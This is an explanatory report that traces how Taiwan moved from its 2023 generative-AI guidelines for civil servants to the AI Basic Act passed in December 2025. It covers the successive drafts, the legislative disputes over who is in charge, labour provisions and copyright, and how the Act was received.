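# Taiwan's path from guidelines on generative AI to an AI Basic Act, 2023–2025

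## The 2023 guidelines for civil servants, and the law that was put off

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act sets out in 20 articles how the government should promote AI and manage its risks. Parliament passed it on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026, the date on the Presidential Office's official text, *人工智慧基本法* (2026). In August 2023, when the cabinet adopted ten points of guidance for civil servants who use generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request), a senior official said there was no timetable for an AI law.

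The premier heads the cabinet, called the Executive Yuan. The legislature is called the Legislative Yuan. Two bodies under the cabinet, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), have handled AI policy. The NSTC succeeded the science ministry. It is a ministry-level body on which many ministers also sit, as Audrey Tang, one of those ministers, has explained. MODA dates from 2022, and Tang was its first head.

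The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has held the presidency since 2016, and the president chooses the premier. Its older rival is the Chinese Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang (KMT). The KMT and the much smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) have together outnumbered the DPP in the legislature since early 2024.

### What a basic act can do

In Taiwan, a basic act is a statute that sets principles for a field, such as the environment or the oceans, and gives the government tasks in it. Detailed rules, such as those on permits and fines, go in other laws. In *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, the copyright scholar 章 (2026) writes that the AI act applies only to the government, not to private firms or individuals. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules for lawyers, the act also places no obligations on the private sector.

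Such an act can turn an ethical code into policy that ministries must follow, and it can set a deadline for them to revise their own laws. It does not fine companies. On 章's reading, it also cannot override a more specific statute, because Taiwan's general law on legislation gives the specific rule priority. 章 gives student theses as an example. Under the Copyright Act a graduate may refuse publication, but the national library must as a rule still let readers see the thesis, because the law on academic degrees is more specific. A basic act on AI would usually be the more general law in such a conflict, so the other statute would prevail.

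A statement of principles would leave open some of the hardest legal questions about AI. *淺談當前人工智慧發展的若干重要法律議題及法制展望* (熊, 2024), a practising lawyer's survey of the field, considers the case of a self-driving car that injures someone. The Civil Code makes the driver of a car liable, but a person who never touched the controls may not count as a driver. The victim might then have a claim only against the manufacturer, under consumer law. Other questions already had answers without an AI statute. The intellectual property office had advised in June 2023 that collecting works to train a model may involve copying them, which needs the owners' permission unless fair use applies, and the Supreme Administrative Court had held that an AI system cannot be the inventor on a patent. 熊 asked whether a basic act would deal with matters such as liability at all, or only announce principles.

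### Bills and a private draft

Legislators introduced several AI bills between 2019 and 2023, none of which became law. According to 章, the first came in May 2019, when Jason Hsu (許毓仁), a KMT legislator, and 20 colleagues introduced a basic act on AI development. 熊 records another bill in 2020. The TPP caucus introduced an AI development bill in September 2022, the first in a party's name, and one on AI "development and management" in December 2023.

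The laws Taiwan enacted in those years were narrower. Two 2018 statutes created "sandboxes" in which firms could test financial technology or unmanned vehicles while exempt from some of the ordinary rules. By June 2024 the economics ministry had approved nearly 20 vehicle trials. In 2019 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines for AI research. Chang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Development on Taiwan's Legal System and Legislation*, attributes the preference for voluntary codes to AI's unfamiliarity at the time, and dates the increase in demand for legislation to ChatGPT's arrival at the end of 2022.

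Chang had a stake in that demand as chief executive of the International AI and Law Research Foundation, a private body that began writing its own basic act in August 2022 and released a draft of 24 articles on 25 March 2023. The *Taiwan Law Review* printed the text that September as *人工智慧基本法草案總說明及草案條文* (2023), in an appendix to an article by Chang and others. The printed text is the foundation's, since its introduction and 24 articles correspond to those that Chang elsewhere describes as the private sector's proposal. Wang's *Legislation of Ethical Norms for Artificial Intelligence* also treats the foundation's text as the civilian counterpart to the NSTC's later one. A reader could easily take the foundation's draft for a government bill, because the explanatory note refers to a plan that "this Yuan" approved in 2018, which is how the cabinet writes about itself, and a sentence in Chang's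 own article credits the draft to the government.

The draft went well beyond what 章 considers a basic act to be. Before putting any AI product on the market, its developer or provider would have had to file technical documents with the sector authority (the ministry or commission responsible for the field) and publish them, except for trade secrets. If an assessment found a risk, a safety monitoring plan would have been required, and for high-risk AI the authority would have had to approve the plan first. Firms would then have had to submit regular safety reports and immediately report any serious harm to people or property. The drafters took the monitoring plans from drug regulation, where companies keep monitoring a medicine after it reaches patients, and cited the European Union's then-unfinished AI Act as a model for grading risk. They also wanted their act to take precedence over other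 laws on any matter it covered.

However, no article set a penalty for firms that ignored these duties. The sector authorities would have needed further legislation to enforce them, so the draft was closer to an ordinary basic act than its wording suggests.

### The ten points

In spring 2023 the city of Taoyuan was planning to use ChatGPT on its citizens' hotline, and Tainan had built a teaching aid with it. The NSTC began compiling guidelines for civil servants in response, Tang told a legislative committee that May, according to the Taipei Times. Lee Kun-tse, a DPP legislator, pointed to Italy's ban on ChatGPT over privacy and asked whether Taiwan would bar its civil servants from using such tools. Tang replied that Italy had since lifted the ban, and gave two principles for the guidelines: officials must scrutinise what the software produces, since it can be false and still look logical,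 and agencies can prevent leaks by running AI offline on servers they fully control.

Focus Taiwan's *Consultation on public sector generative AI use open until July 28* (2023) reported that the NSTC published its draft on 18 July and took comments until 28 July. The cabinet adopted the final version on 31 August. According to the Executive Yuan (2023), Premier Chen Chien-jen told the meeting that generative AI brought risks for individuals, society and national security, and that the guidelines would give agencies a consistent understanding of how to use it properly. The first of the ten points states the two aims of efficiency and avoiding harm.

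戴 (2024), writing for the ethics centre of National Taiwan University Hospital, reproduces the ten points in full. The official handling a matter remains responsible for it. Under point 2, that official makes the final judgement on the risks of AI output and may not let AI replace independent thought. Under point 5, agencies may not fully trust AI output, issue an administrative decision directly from unconfirmed output, or make such output the sole basis for an official decision. An official can therefore rely on a machine-written summary after checking it.

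The Taipei Times reported that the July draft required officials to submit risk-assessment reports, but under the final text they only have to make a judgement. Either the NSTC relaxed the rule after the consultation or the newspaper paraphrased the draft loosely.

The guidelines use their firmest language on secrecy. Point 3 requires officials to write confidential documents themselves, without generative AI, whether the documents are state secrets or only confidential within the administration. Point 4 bars officials from giving a generative AI system confidential official information, personal information or anything their agency has not agreed to make public, and from asking it questions that could involve confidential business or personal data.

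As an exception, Point 4 lets staff use a model on a closed local system once their agency has confirmed that the environment is secure. How far they may use it depends on how confidential the material is. The NSTC's FAQ, which 戴 summarises, defines "closed" as cut off from outside networks and exchanging no data with them. Rented computing power can also qualify if the machines are in Taiwan, the virtual server is reserved for the agency and its designated users, and they connect through a virtual private network or a dedicated line. This is looser than Tang's two principles of May because the agency need not own the hardware.

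The scope of the exception is less clear. It appears in the point about input, while the ban on drafting confidential documents has no exception of its own. Read literally, the guidelines would let an official put graded material into a closed model and question it, but not have it write a confidential memo based on the answers.

Point 6 requires agencies that use generative AI in their work or services to disclose this "appropriately", but does not specify when or in what form. Point 7 refers agencies to the existing rules on information security, personal data and copyright, and allows them to write their own rules. Premier Chen went further and directed every ministry and agency to do so. MODA was to lead on standards and training. Under point 8, an agency must require winning bidders for its contracts to heed the guidelines and follow any internal rules the agency has made.

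The guidelines applied directly only to the cabinet and the agencies under it. Point 9 allowed state-owned companies, public schools and government-funded foundations to apply them, and point 10 allowed all other public bodies to draw on them when writing their own. City governments are not agencies of the cabinet, so Taoyuan and Tainan, whose plans had prompted the guidelines, did not have to follow them. Neither did the courts, which are run by a separate branch of government, the Judicial Yuan. Chang notes that in the same month the Judicial Yuan announced an AI system to draft judgments in unsafe-driving and fraud cases for judges to consult.

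None of the ten points carries a penalty. They are titled "reference" guidelines, and 熊 classes them as closer to policy or administrative guidance than to law. An official who leaked personal data into a chatbot could still face consequences under data protection law, but those existed before August 2023. Article 19 of the 2025 Act later made rules on government use a legal duty.

Bodies covered by the guidelines could still take them seriously. 戴 counts the hospital among these bodies and tells its staff not to use generative AI for medical records, citing the guidelines and a health ministry official's view that doctors must write the records themselves. 戴 also says that researchers there should check, before seeking ethical approval, whether anyone can still be identified from the patient data they plan to put into an AI system.

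### From September to no timetable

The guidelines were meant to accompany a statute. In early June 2023, the cabinet presented a four-year AI plan with the goal of an industry worth more than NT$250 billion (about US$8 billion) and said it would produce a draft basic act in September, according to AI Taiwan's *Executive Yuan announces artificial intelligence plan*. On 4 July, Vice Premier Cheng Wen-tsan also said the draft would come in September, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan looking to propose a basic AI law in September* (2023). Chang reports that by then the NSTC could list seven subjects for the draft, including privacy, risk management and the promotion of industry.

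Two weeks later, on 18 July, the NSTC's minister, Wu Tsung-tsong, presented the draft guidelines and said that work on a basic law was under way. But around the same time the reporters Chuang and Wu wrote, in *NSTC to hold off on basic AI law proposal over concerns*, that the council would hold the proposal back because it might hinder innovation. Both reports may well be right, since officials can keep drafting a bill without hurrying to submit it. In early August, according to Chang, the cabinet postponed the September release. The Taipei Times reported that on 31 August, the day the guidelines passed, Lin Minn-tsong, a deputy minister at the NSTC, said that there was no timeline for an AI act and that drafting one would depend on how AI developed in Taiwan and abroad.

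Officials said they postponed the draft in August because AI was changing too fast and had too many uses, and the draft needed time to take in new technology and ethical norms. Chang adds that the NSTC worried that regulating early would hurt industry. Chang advocated a law, so had no motive to make the delay look reasonable, and the account fits both Lin's remark and the July report about innovation. The doubts also predated the September promise. When MODA, the NSTC and the National Development Council, the government's planning agency, set up a joint forum on digital law in 2022, some participants called a law premature and wanted each ministry to start with guidelines for self-regulation.

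The financial regulator published six principles for AI in finance in October 2023 and draft guidelines in December, again as guidance without legal force. But in November 2023 the NSTC again announced plans for a basic act, according to Chuang and Ke's *Has Taiwan's AI Basic Act stalled again?*. In March 2024, a week after the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act, KMT legislators proposed their own basic act at a news conference held with Chang's foundation, according to the Taipei Times (2024). By May the NSTC had a new minister, Wu Cheng-wen, who told the legislature that he hoped to have the cabinet's version ready by the end of October. The council published a draft for consultation on 15 July 2024.

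The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* dates the cabinet's planning for the law to 2024 and does not mention the draft that ministers had promised for September 2023.

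## The first official draft and the cabinet's revision, 2024–2025

Wu Cheng-wen had planned to publish the NSTC's draft in August 2024, but the council released it a month early, on 15 July. The council gave its reasons in a statement quoted by the Taiwanese news site BlockTempo. It said AI was affecting fields from medicine and finance to farming and public services, and could bring new risks to individuals and society as well as benefits. It said major countries were therefore looking for principles to govern AI, and cited the EU's AI Act, which it described as focused on people's rights, and the US president's 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.

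These examples help explain the change of course since August 2023, when Lin Minn-tsong had made any law depend on developments in Taiwan and abroad. President Biden signed the order two months later, and the European Parliament then voted on the AI Act. Domestic politics may have added pressure, since the opposition parties now had enough votes to pass an AI law of their own, but this is an inference from the timing.

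The planned contents had changed much less. The 2024 draft covers all the subjects that the NSTC listed in July 2023, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported them. The year's delay therefore seems to have been about whether to legislate at all.

Ministers emphasised different aims. Wu said the law would balance industry, innovation and human rights. Cho Jung-tai, the new premier, told the legislature in June 2024 that it would centre on human autonomy, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, and spoke of "democratic" AI innovation. When the cabinet approved its bill in August 2025, he talked more about industry. *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), a summary by the law firm TIPLO, lists the aims at that point as encouraging innovation, keeping pace with international standards and making Taiwan an "AI island", while also protecting intellectual property and personal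 data.

### The eighteen articles

Article 2 of the 2024 draft defined AI as a machine-based system that can operate autonomously. Such a system has explicit or implicit objectives, takes input or senses its surroundings, and uses machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment. According to Tseng and Huang's summary for the law firm Lee and Li, *NSTC announced the draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, the definition was meant to distinguish AI from other software.

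Most of the wording in Taiwan's definition of AI follows the OECD's. But the OECD's definition depends on whether a system infers from its input how to generate output, and it does not mention machine learning. Read literally, Taiwan's definition would exclude a program that decides on loans using only rules written by people.

Article 3 listed seven principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI. K&L Gates' *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024) gives the foreign text behind each one:

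- Sustainable development and well-being: consider social fairness and the environment, and use education and training to narrow the digital divide. The model was the code of conduct for AI developers from the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative.
- Human autonomy: respect basic rights and cultural values, and keep AI under human supervision. This came from the OECD's recommendation on AI.
- Privacy and data governance: collect no more personal data than necessary, while opening non-sensitive data for reuse. The source was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022.
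- Security and safety: protect AI systems against attack and make them robust. The drafters used the US blueprint and Singapore's proposed framework for generative AI.
- Transparency and explainability: disclose or label AI output so that people can judge its risks. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines were the reference.
- Fairness and non-discrimination: avoid algorithmic bias as far as possible, again following the US blueprint.
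- Accountability: take responsibility both within an organisation and towards society, as in Singapore's framework.

The NSTC cited the EU's AI Act as a reason to legislate, but took its principles from these foreign voluntary codes.

The next articles aimed to promote the AI industry. The government was to plan resources for AI and could offer subsidies, investment, tax breaks or financing (Article 4). It was also to ensure that officials did not interpret existing laws in ways that held back new technology (Article 5). Sector authorities could set up sandboxes for testing new AI products (Article 6). Further articles covered partnerships with companies, international cooperation and AI education.

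Under Article 15, the government was to build mechanisms for opening, sharing and reusing data, and to improve the quality and quantity of data available for AI. Training results were to uphold Taiwan's multicultural values and respect intellectual property. Under Article 14, the personal data authority would help other agencies avoid unnecessary data collection and build privacy protection into systems from the start. Taiwan had not yet set up the commission that was to take on this job.

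Under Article 13, the government was to prevent skill gaps, protect labour rights and help people who lost their jobs to AI find new ones, taking account of their abilities. It did not give workers a right to retraining or compensation, or require employers to consult staff before bringing in AI.

Article 16 went further than the 2023 guidelines on government use of AI. Agencies using AI in their work would have to assess the risks, plan how to respond to them, and write rules of use or internal controls.

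Nearly every duty in the draft fell on government. Tseng and Huang conclude that, like other basic acts, it set no specific regulatory requirements for AI. Shan's *NSTC proposes draft act to manage AI development* suggests an exception, reporting that agencies would manage their use of AI partly by asking foreign operators to open an office in Taiwan. But TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024) says the authorities would draw up rules on foreign AI products later, so the local office was probably an example of what those rules could contain. Companies would have faced new obligations only once sector authorities or the legislature had written them.

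### The consultation

Shan reported that the NSTC had discussed the draft with industry leaders, university deans and officials before publishing it. The public then had 60 days, until 13 September 2024, to comment. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan rolls out draft artificial intelligence law* (2024) called the text "generally vague".

The Judicial Reform Foundation, a civil society group that works on the rule of law, made a similar complaint in much more detail. It supported a statute over patchwork administrative policies. But it compared the draft to a train that could accelerate and had no brakes, because the articles promoting AI had no matching controls.

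The foundation mainly demanded rights that people could assert. It proposed a right to privacy that included anonymity, and a right to autonomy that included withdrawing from a system and having a genuine alternative to it. It also wanted the law to name a competent authority, set a deadline for revising other laws, and ban some uses, as the EU had done with social scoring.

The foundation's most persuasive argument is its comparison with Taiwan's other basic acts. The education act recognises students' rights and requires the government to provide remedies when someone infringes them. The communications and ocean acts gave the government two years to review its laws, and the Indigenous peoples act gave it three. A basic act can therefore contain rights and deadlines, and the NSTC chose to leave them out.

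The foundation also argued that a basic act should not authorise ministries to make regulations, as Article 10 did for risk classification. This is hard to reconcile with its demand for binding controls and a workable system of accountability, which would usually need such regulations. It could avoid the conflict by putting the rights and bans in the basic act and the detailed powers in other statutes, but those statutes would take longer.

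The foundation also criticised the draft for defining only one term, AI, and for using "autonomous operation", "machine learning" and "algorithm" in that definition without explaining them. The EU's act defines 68 terms, including "risk". The missing definitions mattered most for the research exemption, since a company could say that a product already in use was still in testing.

Wang found the principles of the NSTC and Chang's foundation close to those of other major countries, but disagreed with how both had turned their principles into articles of law.

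Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, criticises Taiwan's policy more broadly in *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限* (2025), a study of the EU's AI Act. Lin argues that policy favours industrial innovation and neglects the need for regulation, and that Taiwan has no overall regulatory strategy or legislation for particular sectors. Lin also argues that Taiwan concentrates on protecting personal data, which cannot replace AI law, and that too few of the groups with a stake in AI take part in making policy. Lin submitted the article in January 2024, so the criticism is aimed more at the wider system than at the NSTC's text.

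A Dutch case that Lin describes shows why data protection may not be enough. Uber and Ola drivers won a ruling that the platforms had to explain the automated systems that had cut off their work. Lin reads EU data protection law as entitling them to that explanation but giving them no way to challenge whether the companies should use such systems at all. Taiwan's draft would not have closed this gap, because its privacy article assigned tasks to officials without giving individuals any new rights. Lin concludes that Taiwan should study the differences, but does not conclude that it should copy the EU's law.

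### From the NSTC to MODA

The NSTC sent its draft to the cabinet on 22 October 2024. A little over a month later, Ko Ju-chun, a KMT legislator, complained to Wu that it had still not reached the legislature, and passed on a rumour that the cabinet was rewriting it heavily. According to BlockTempo, Wu replied that officials were reviewing related guidelines and sector laws, and that the direction had not changed much. He expected the bill to reach the legislature no later than the first session of 2025.

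On 26 February 2025 the cabinet handed the bill to MODA. According to 章, the official reasons were that AI affected national security and people's rights, including through high-risk uses, and that MODA was already responsible for managing AI risks and for data governance. The ministry was to see the bill through the legislative process and interpret its articles afterwards. The NSTC's draft had already assigned MODA to produce a risk classification framework, so the transfer made one ministry responsible for both the framework and the bill.

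MODA's record on data was a weaker argument for the move. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates public agencies, examined Taiwan's efforts to build language models in traditional Chinese. It found that only 58 public-sector datasets had gone into the training material for TAIDE, a model backed by the NSTC. The government's open data platform carried only two of them in full. The investigators faulted MODA for neglecting the problem and the cabinet for failing to coordinate and supervise the work. Article 15 of the NSTC's draft addressed this shortage but set no target or deadline.

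MODA was also responsible for promoting an industry that the law might later restrict. Its minister, Huang Yen-nun, told a legislative committee that MODA would lead a programme to build a software platform industry worth a trillion Taiwan dollars, according to a report by 吳承諦 for the financial news site 鉅亨網. At the same hearing, he said the ministry had amended some articles of the NSTC's draft after two meetings, and that the text was in legal review at the cabinet.

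The cabinet approved the bill on 28 August 2025. The legislative session ended the next day (Tseng and Cheng, 2025, *Executive Yuan Releases its Version of Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*), so legislators could not take up the bill until the autumn.

### What the cabinet changed

K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) describes the cabinet bill as a slightly revised version of the 2024 draft, and the order of the articles supports this. The bill has 17 articles instead of 18 because it omits the draft's Article 5, on keeping existing laws from holding back new technology. The later articles stay in the same order, each numbered one lower. For example, test environments moved from Article 6 to Article 5, and government use of AI from Article 16 to Article 15.

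| Subject | 2024 draft | Cabinet bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | "Machine-based system" (Art. 2) | "System" (Art. 2) |
| Keeping old laws from hindering new technology | Separate article (Art. 5) | No separate article |
| Harms the government must prevent | Harm to people, property, social order or the environment, among others (Art. 9) | National security added (Art. 8) |
| Risk rules by sector authorities | Optional (Art. 10) | Required where needed (Art. 9) |
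| Liability rules | For AI applications, by risk class (Art. 12) | For high-risk applications (Art. 11) |
| Whom sector authorities consult where the law has gaps | NSTC (Art. 17) | MODA (Art. 16) |

The new definition makes little practical difference because a system that uses machine learning must run on a machine. The legislature kept the cabinet's wording, as the Presidential Office's text of the Act shows.

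Accounts of the bill differ on whether test environments are mandatory. Lee and Li's *Draft of AI Basic Act Released* describes them as mandatory, but Tseng and Cheng, of the same firm, and TIPLO describe them as optional. They were optional in the 2024 draft, so the bill probably kept them optional.

The opening of Article 3 of the cabinet's bill, quoted in a blog post (裴七, 2025, *對於人工智慧法案,我有問題*), requires AI research and use to follow the seven principles but does not specify who must comply. Tseng and Huang describe the 2024 version as addressed to the government. Read literally, the cabinet's wording could also cover private developers, but the article gave nobody a way to enforce it.

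The bill's explanatory notes specified that the principle of human autonomy includes rights over a person's name, likeness and voice. Under the accountability principle, developers, deployers and end users would each bear responsibility suited to their role. 章 argues that these notes protect copyright even though none of the principles names it, since a developer who profits from other people's works should have to obtain a licence. However, the accountability note covers only responsibility in general, so the duty to obtain a licence would have to come from the Copyright Act.

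The bill adopted little of what the Judicial Reform Foundation had asked for. It turned the optional sector rules into a qualified duty and, according to K&L Gates, excluded real-world testing from the research exemption. But it did not list individuals' rights, and it still defined only the term AI. It also named no competent authority, an omission that 章 says is usual for a basic act. Neither TIPLO nor Lee and Li mentions a deadline for ministries to revise their laws.

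## What the legislature changed in 2025, and how the Act was received

Two legislative committees had already finished their first review of the opposition's AI bills when the cabinet submitted its own on 28 August 2025. The Act that passed in December has 20 articles, three more than the cabinet bill. The legislature added several provisions that the KMT and the TPP wanted and the cabinet did not.

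### From the April hearing to the third reading

Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞), the KMT legislator who had complained about the cabinet's delay in 2024, was convener of the Education and Culture Committee in spring 2025 and held the legislature's first public hearing on an AI basic act on 16 April. On 14 May the committee sat jointly with the Transportation Committee to question officials about seven bills. The Legislative Yuan's *立法院第11屆第3會期教育及文化、交通委員會第1次聯席會議* (2025) lists the lead sponsors as Ko, Chiu Jo-hua (邱若華), Lo Ting-wei (羅廷瑋), Wan Mei-ling (萬美玲), Hsu Yu-chen (許宇甄), Chang Chia-chun (張嘉郡) and Lin Chien-chi (林倩綺), all KMT members.

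Ko's bill had the most signatures, 37. Ko began the presentation of the bill with data, saying that OpenAI was spending at least hundreds of millions of US dollars a year on content from publishers and media databases, and that the head of Anthropic thought training a model could cost US$100 billion in 2027. Ko argued that research institutes, non-profits and start-ups could not afford such sums, so the state should build a database of training material.

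Other parties also had bills, and Chuang and Kuo, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, count as many as 14 alternative versions. Fan Yun (范雲), a DPP legislator, introduced one with 17 colleagues. In the bill's notes, they raised the complaint of news and publishing organisations abroad that AI developers had trained on their content without paying reasonably for it. In its own bill, the TPP caucus wanted AI developers to disclose relevant information, within the limits of national security, people's rights and industry's interests, and the government to reward companies that put their data into a shared platform.

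The committees met again on 11 June. DPP legislators asked them to wait for the cabinet's text, which MODA was to submit by 15 July. It had not arrived by 4 August, when the committees completed their review. According to the Taipei Times, they agreed on only the title and three provisions, which covered the government's duty to promote AI, incentives for industry, and the sharing of data for training. They left the rest to talks between the party caucuses.

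KMT members attacked the delay at the August meeting. Ko Chih-en (柯志恩) did not believe the explanation that ministries were still negotiating, and said that the previous president's administration had unveiled a draft act in 2019. The bill 章 records for that year, however, came from a KMT legislator, Jason Hsu. Huang Chien-hao (黃健豪) complained about the handling of personal data protection. When Huang raised it, officials replied that they could only "assist", because the agency responsible for the data protection law had no authority beyond that law.

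The cabinet bill arrived at the end of that month, but the talks remained slow. In October Lin I-chin (林宜瑾), a DPP legislator, told the Taipei Times that the parties still disagreed on the title, the agency in charge and the definition of AI, although the committees had supposedly settled the title in August. Lin asked legislators to respect the administration's expertise.

The legislature passed the Act at its third and final reading on 23 December. The KMT and TPP supported the article naming an authority and the DPP opposed it, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025), which gives no vote count. The president promulgated the Act on 14 January 2026.

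### Who is in charge

Article 2 makes the NSTC the central authority for the Act and city and county governments the local ones. The cabinet bill had not named any authority. By 章's count, six KMT bills provided for a central authority: those of Ko, Chiu, Wan, Hsu, Hsieh Yi-fong (謝衣鳯) and Lin Szu-ming (林思銘). The DPP objected that basic acts traditionally do not specify one. But the Judicial Reform Foundation, which had no stake in the party contest, had asked for a named authority in 2024.

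The choice of the NSTC is harder to explain, since the cabinet had moved the bill from the NSTC to MODA in February 2025. Under Article 18 of the Act, a sector authority that finds a gap in the law consults the NSTC, whereas the cabinet bill had given that role to MODA. But MODA still writes the risk classification framework. Chuang and Kuo wrote the day after the vote that it was unclear which of the two would manage the detailed rules. Tseng, in *Taiwan's strategic leap into AI*, calls the NSTC the primary regulator but notes that many operational tasks go to MODA. "Regulator" overstates the NSTC's role, because apart from its general title, the Act gives it only two specific jobs, advising on gaps in the law and providing staff for a new committee.

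Article 6 creates the National AI Strategy Special Committee. The premier convenes it, and its members are scholars, representatives of civil groups and industry, ministers, agency heads, and mayors and county magistrates. It coordinates and supervises AI affairs across the country and draws up national guidelines for AI development. It must meet at least once a year and whenever an emergency arises. Ko and Hsu proposed the committee, and Ko told the May session that it would bring together work spread over many ministries.

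The cabinet replied in a written report to the same session that existing channels between ministries, or a task force, could handle a major AI incident, and that its meetings on digital policy and law could take on the subject. Three ministers without portfolio chaired those meetings, which had four groups, on AI law, personal data, data innovation and digital services. Critics cited by Chuang and Kuo similarly argued that the committee would duplicate this work. 章 expects the committee to replace some of the meetings' functions, which would reduce the overlap. Unlike the meetings, the committee also gives outside experts, civil groups and local governments seats beside the premier. The cabinet lost the argument and announced the committee in May 2026, as Chung (2026) reported in *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*.

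### Reports, jobs and a deadline

Under Article 10, the government must publish yearly reports on the results of its AI policy, with an evaluation, and use them to adjust its spending. The duty covers research, infrastructure, subsidies and tax breaks, so a ministry could comply without reporting any harm caused by AI. 章 traces the article's incentives for industry partly to the TPP's proposal, but does not say who proposed the reporting requirement.

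The labour duties, now in Article 15, hardly changed from the 2024 draft. The article's first sentence is odd because it directs the government to use AI to secure labour rights and does not mention protecting workers from AI. Ko had described the same aim in May.

In its opinion on AI and human rights, *臺灣人工智慧發展的人權治理意見書*, the National Human Rights Commission (2025) cited a €32 million fine that the French data protection authority imposed on Amazon's logistics company, which had used handheld scanners to track how fast employees worked and when they paused. The commission asked the government to prevent such monitoring and to build a full system of retraining and job placement. Article 15 contains no rule on monitoring and gives workers no way to challenge it.

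Article 18 is the most useful addition for anyone who wants binding rules. It requires the government to review its laws and administrative measures against the Act, amend or repeal those that conflict with it, and pass any that are missing, all within two years, by January 2028. The Act sets no consequence for a ministry that misses this deadline. The Judicial Reform Foundation had asked for such a deadline in 2024. Some of the work had already begun. 章 lists a MODA bill on data sharing, a health ministry bill on national insurance data, and an amendment to the law on industrial innovation that would define AI products and services.

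### Article 11 and copyright

Article 11 has two parts that bear on copyright. The first requires the government to provide "fair use", support and subsidies when developers build, train and test AI, and to improve the relevant laws. Under the second, if the interpretation or application of those laws conflicts with other laws, promoting new technologies and services takes priority, as long as the outcome is consistent with the Act's seven principles.

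The cabinet bill contained neither the sentence on fair use nor the rule on conflicts. The 2024 draft had a milder version of that rule, under which other laws should not be interpreted in ways that hinder new technology. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights warned in *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* that this could place the act above data protection law, financial supervision and the rules on medical devices. The cabinet left that article out of its bill in August 2025. But Ko's and Hsu's bills, which the committees had been considering since May, dealt with the same subject, and both contained the sentence on fair use. Only Ko's had the rule on conflicts, while Hsu's would have let the central authority write detailed rules on fair use and support.

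Both sponsors wrote that AI research cannot avoid conflicts with older laws, for example over training data, funding and liability for research, so the state should actively support or protect it within the limits of the principles. Ko's original text went further than the Act by giving priority to protecting the supply of new technologies and services, and by adding that other laws should be amended if necessary.

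章, a copyright scholar and former official of the intellectual property office, objects that a government cannot "provide" fair use. In copyright law the term means using a work without the owner's permission. There are two ways to establish it. Either the use falls under an exception in the Copyright Act, which only the legislature can write, or a court weighs the facts of the case. The court looks in particular at four things:

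- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the work
- how much of the work was used, and how important that part is
- the effect on the work's market and value

The cabinet and its ministries can subsidise an AI developer, but because they are neither legislature nor court, they cannot declare the developer's copying fair. They could draft an amendment that makes all training fair use, which the legislature would have to pass. 章 opposes such an amendment because authors would lose their share of the profits from AI.

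The article uses the Copyright Act's term for fair use (合理使用), and officials and courts will have to apply that wording, though the sponsors may have meant something looser. In their explanatory notes, they wrote of the "reasonable utilisation" (合理利用) of training data, which could mean access to data on sensible terms.

章 also objects that the rule on conflicts cannot displace the priority that Taiwan's general law on legislation gives to specific statutes, and finds it unclear which laws Article 11 means by "relevant" and which by "other". The general law on legislation is itself an ordinary statute, so a later one can in principle make an exception to it, but one would expect so large an exception to be explicit. Article 11 only states a priority for interpreting and applying laws, so it is more likely to influence cases where a statute is ambiguous than to override a clear one. On this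 reading, the human rights association's fear of a general override looks exaggerated.

MODA's bill on data sharing defines government data to include material that agencies have "obtained", which can include works under someone else's copyright. 章 warns that an agency opening its data to AI developers could rely on Article 11 to release those works as well. It is unclear, for example, whether the national library could release theses for training a language model if their authors had refused publication. 章 "would rather believe" that it could not, because doing so would breach the seven principles.

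That answer depends on what the principles cover, and the legislature dropped the principle that would have settled it, the protection of intellectual property. Wan's bill had listed this as a separate principle, citing the intellectual property office's 2023 advice that training can involve copying. Ko, the legislator behind the rule on conflicts, included it in an amendment with 29 colleagues, and so was willing to let copyright limit that rule. 章 infers that legislators left the principle out because they feared it would slow AI down. Intellectual property now appears only in Article 13, on data, much as it did in the 2024 draft.

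章 tries to recover the lost principle from the others. Respect for human autonomy, for instance, covers the personal bond between authors and their works, and transparency could require developers to disclose their training data. Only transparency would help much in practice, because an author who does not know that a developer copied a book cannot ask for payment. However, the Act's wording on transparency covers disclosing or labelling AI output, not training data.

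Two proposals would settle the matter more directly. 章 suggests using the Act's budget provisions to help AI developers pay for licences, and wants the economics ministry to draw up standard licence terms. Ko's speech gives this approach some support, since it described OpenAI paying publishers for content. 李姿儀 and 李諺樺 (2026), in *文化創意永續與技術發展並進*, propose adding an exception for data mining to the Copyright Act itself, combined with transparency, reasonable payment and a right for creators to opt out. The exception would go through the legislature, as 章 says any new one must, but it would drop the requirement of prior permission that 章 defends. Article 11 had not settled the question by July 2026, when 章 wrote in *AI模型訓練之授權利用著作討論* (2026) that it was still unclear whether developers could claim fair use for training.

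### The reception

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) welcomed the Act, saying that it had visited legislators to discuss their proposals and that everyone's efforts had gradually made the text more comprehensive. This account played down earlier disagreement. According to Chuang and Kuo, both MODA and the NSTC had told the committees that some provisions were inadvisable, but the opposition majority kept them.

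Ko said the Act was only a beginning. TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025) reports that Ko wanted clearer rules for self-driving vehicles and for products combining AI with blockchain, and asked all parties to work together on them.

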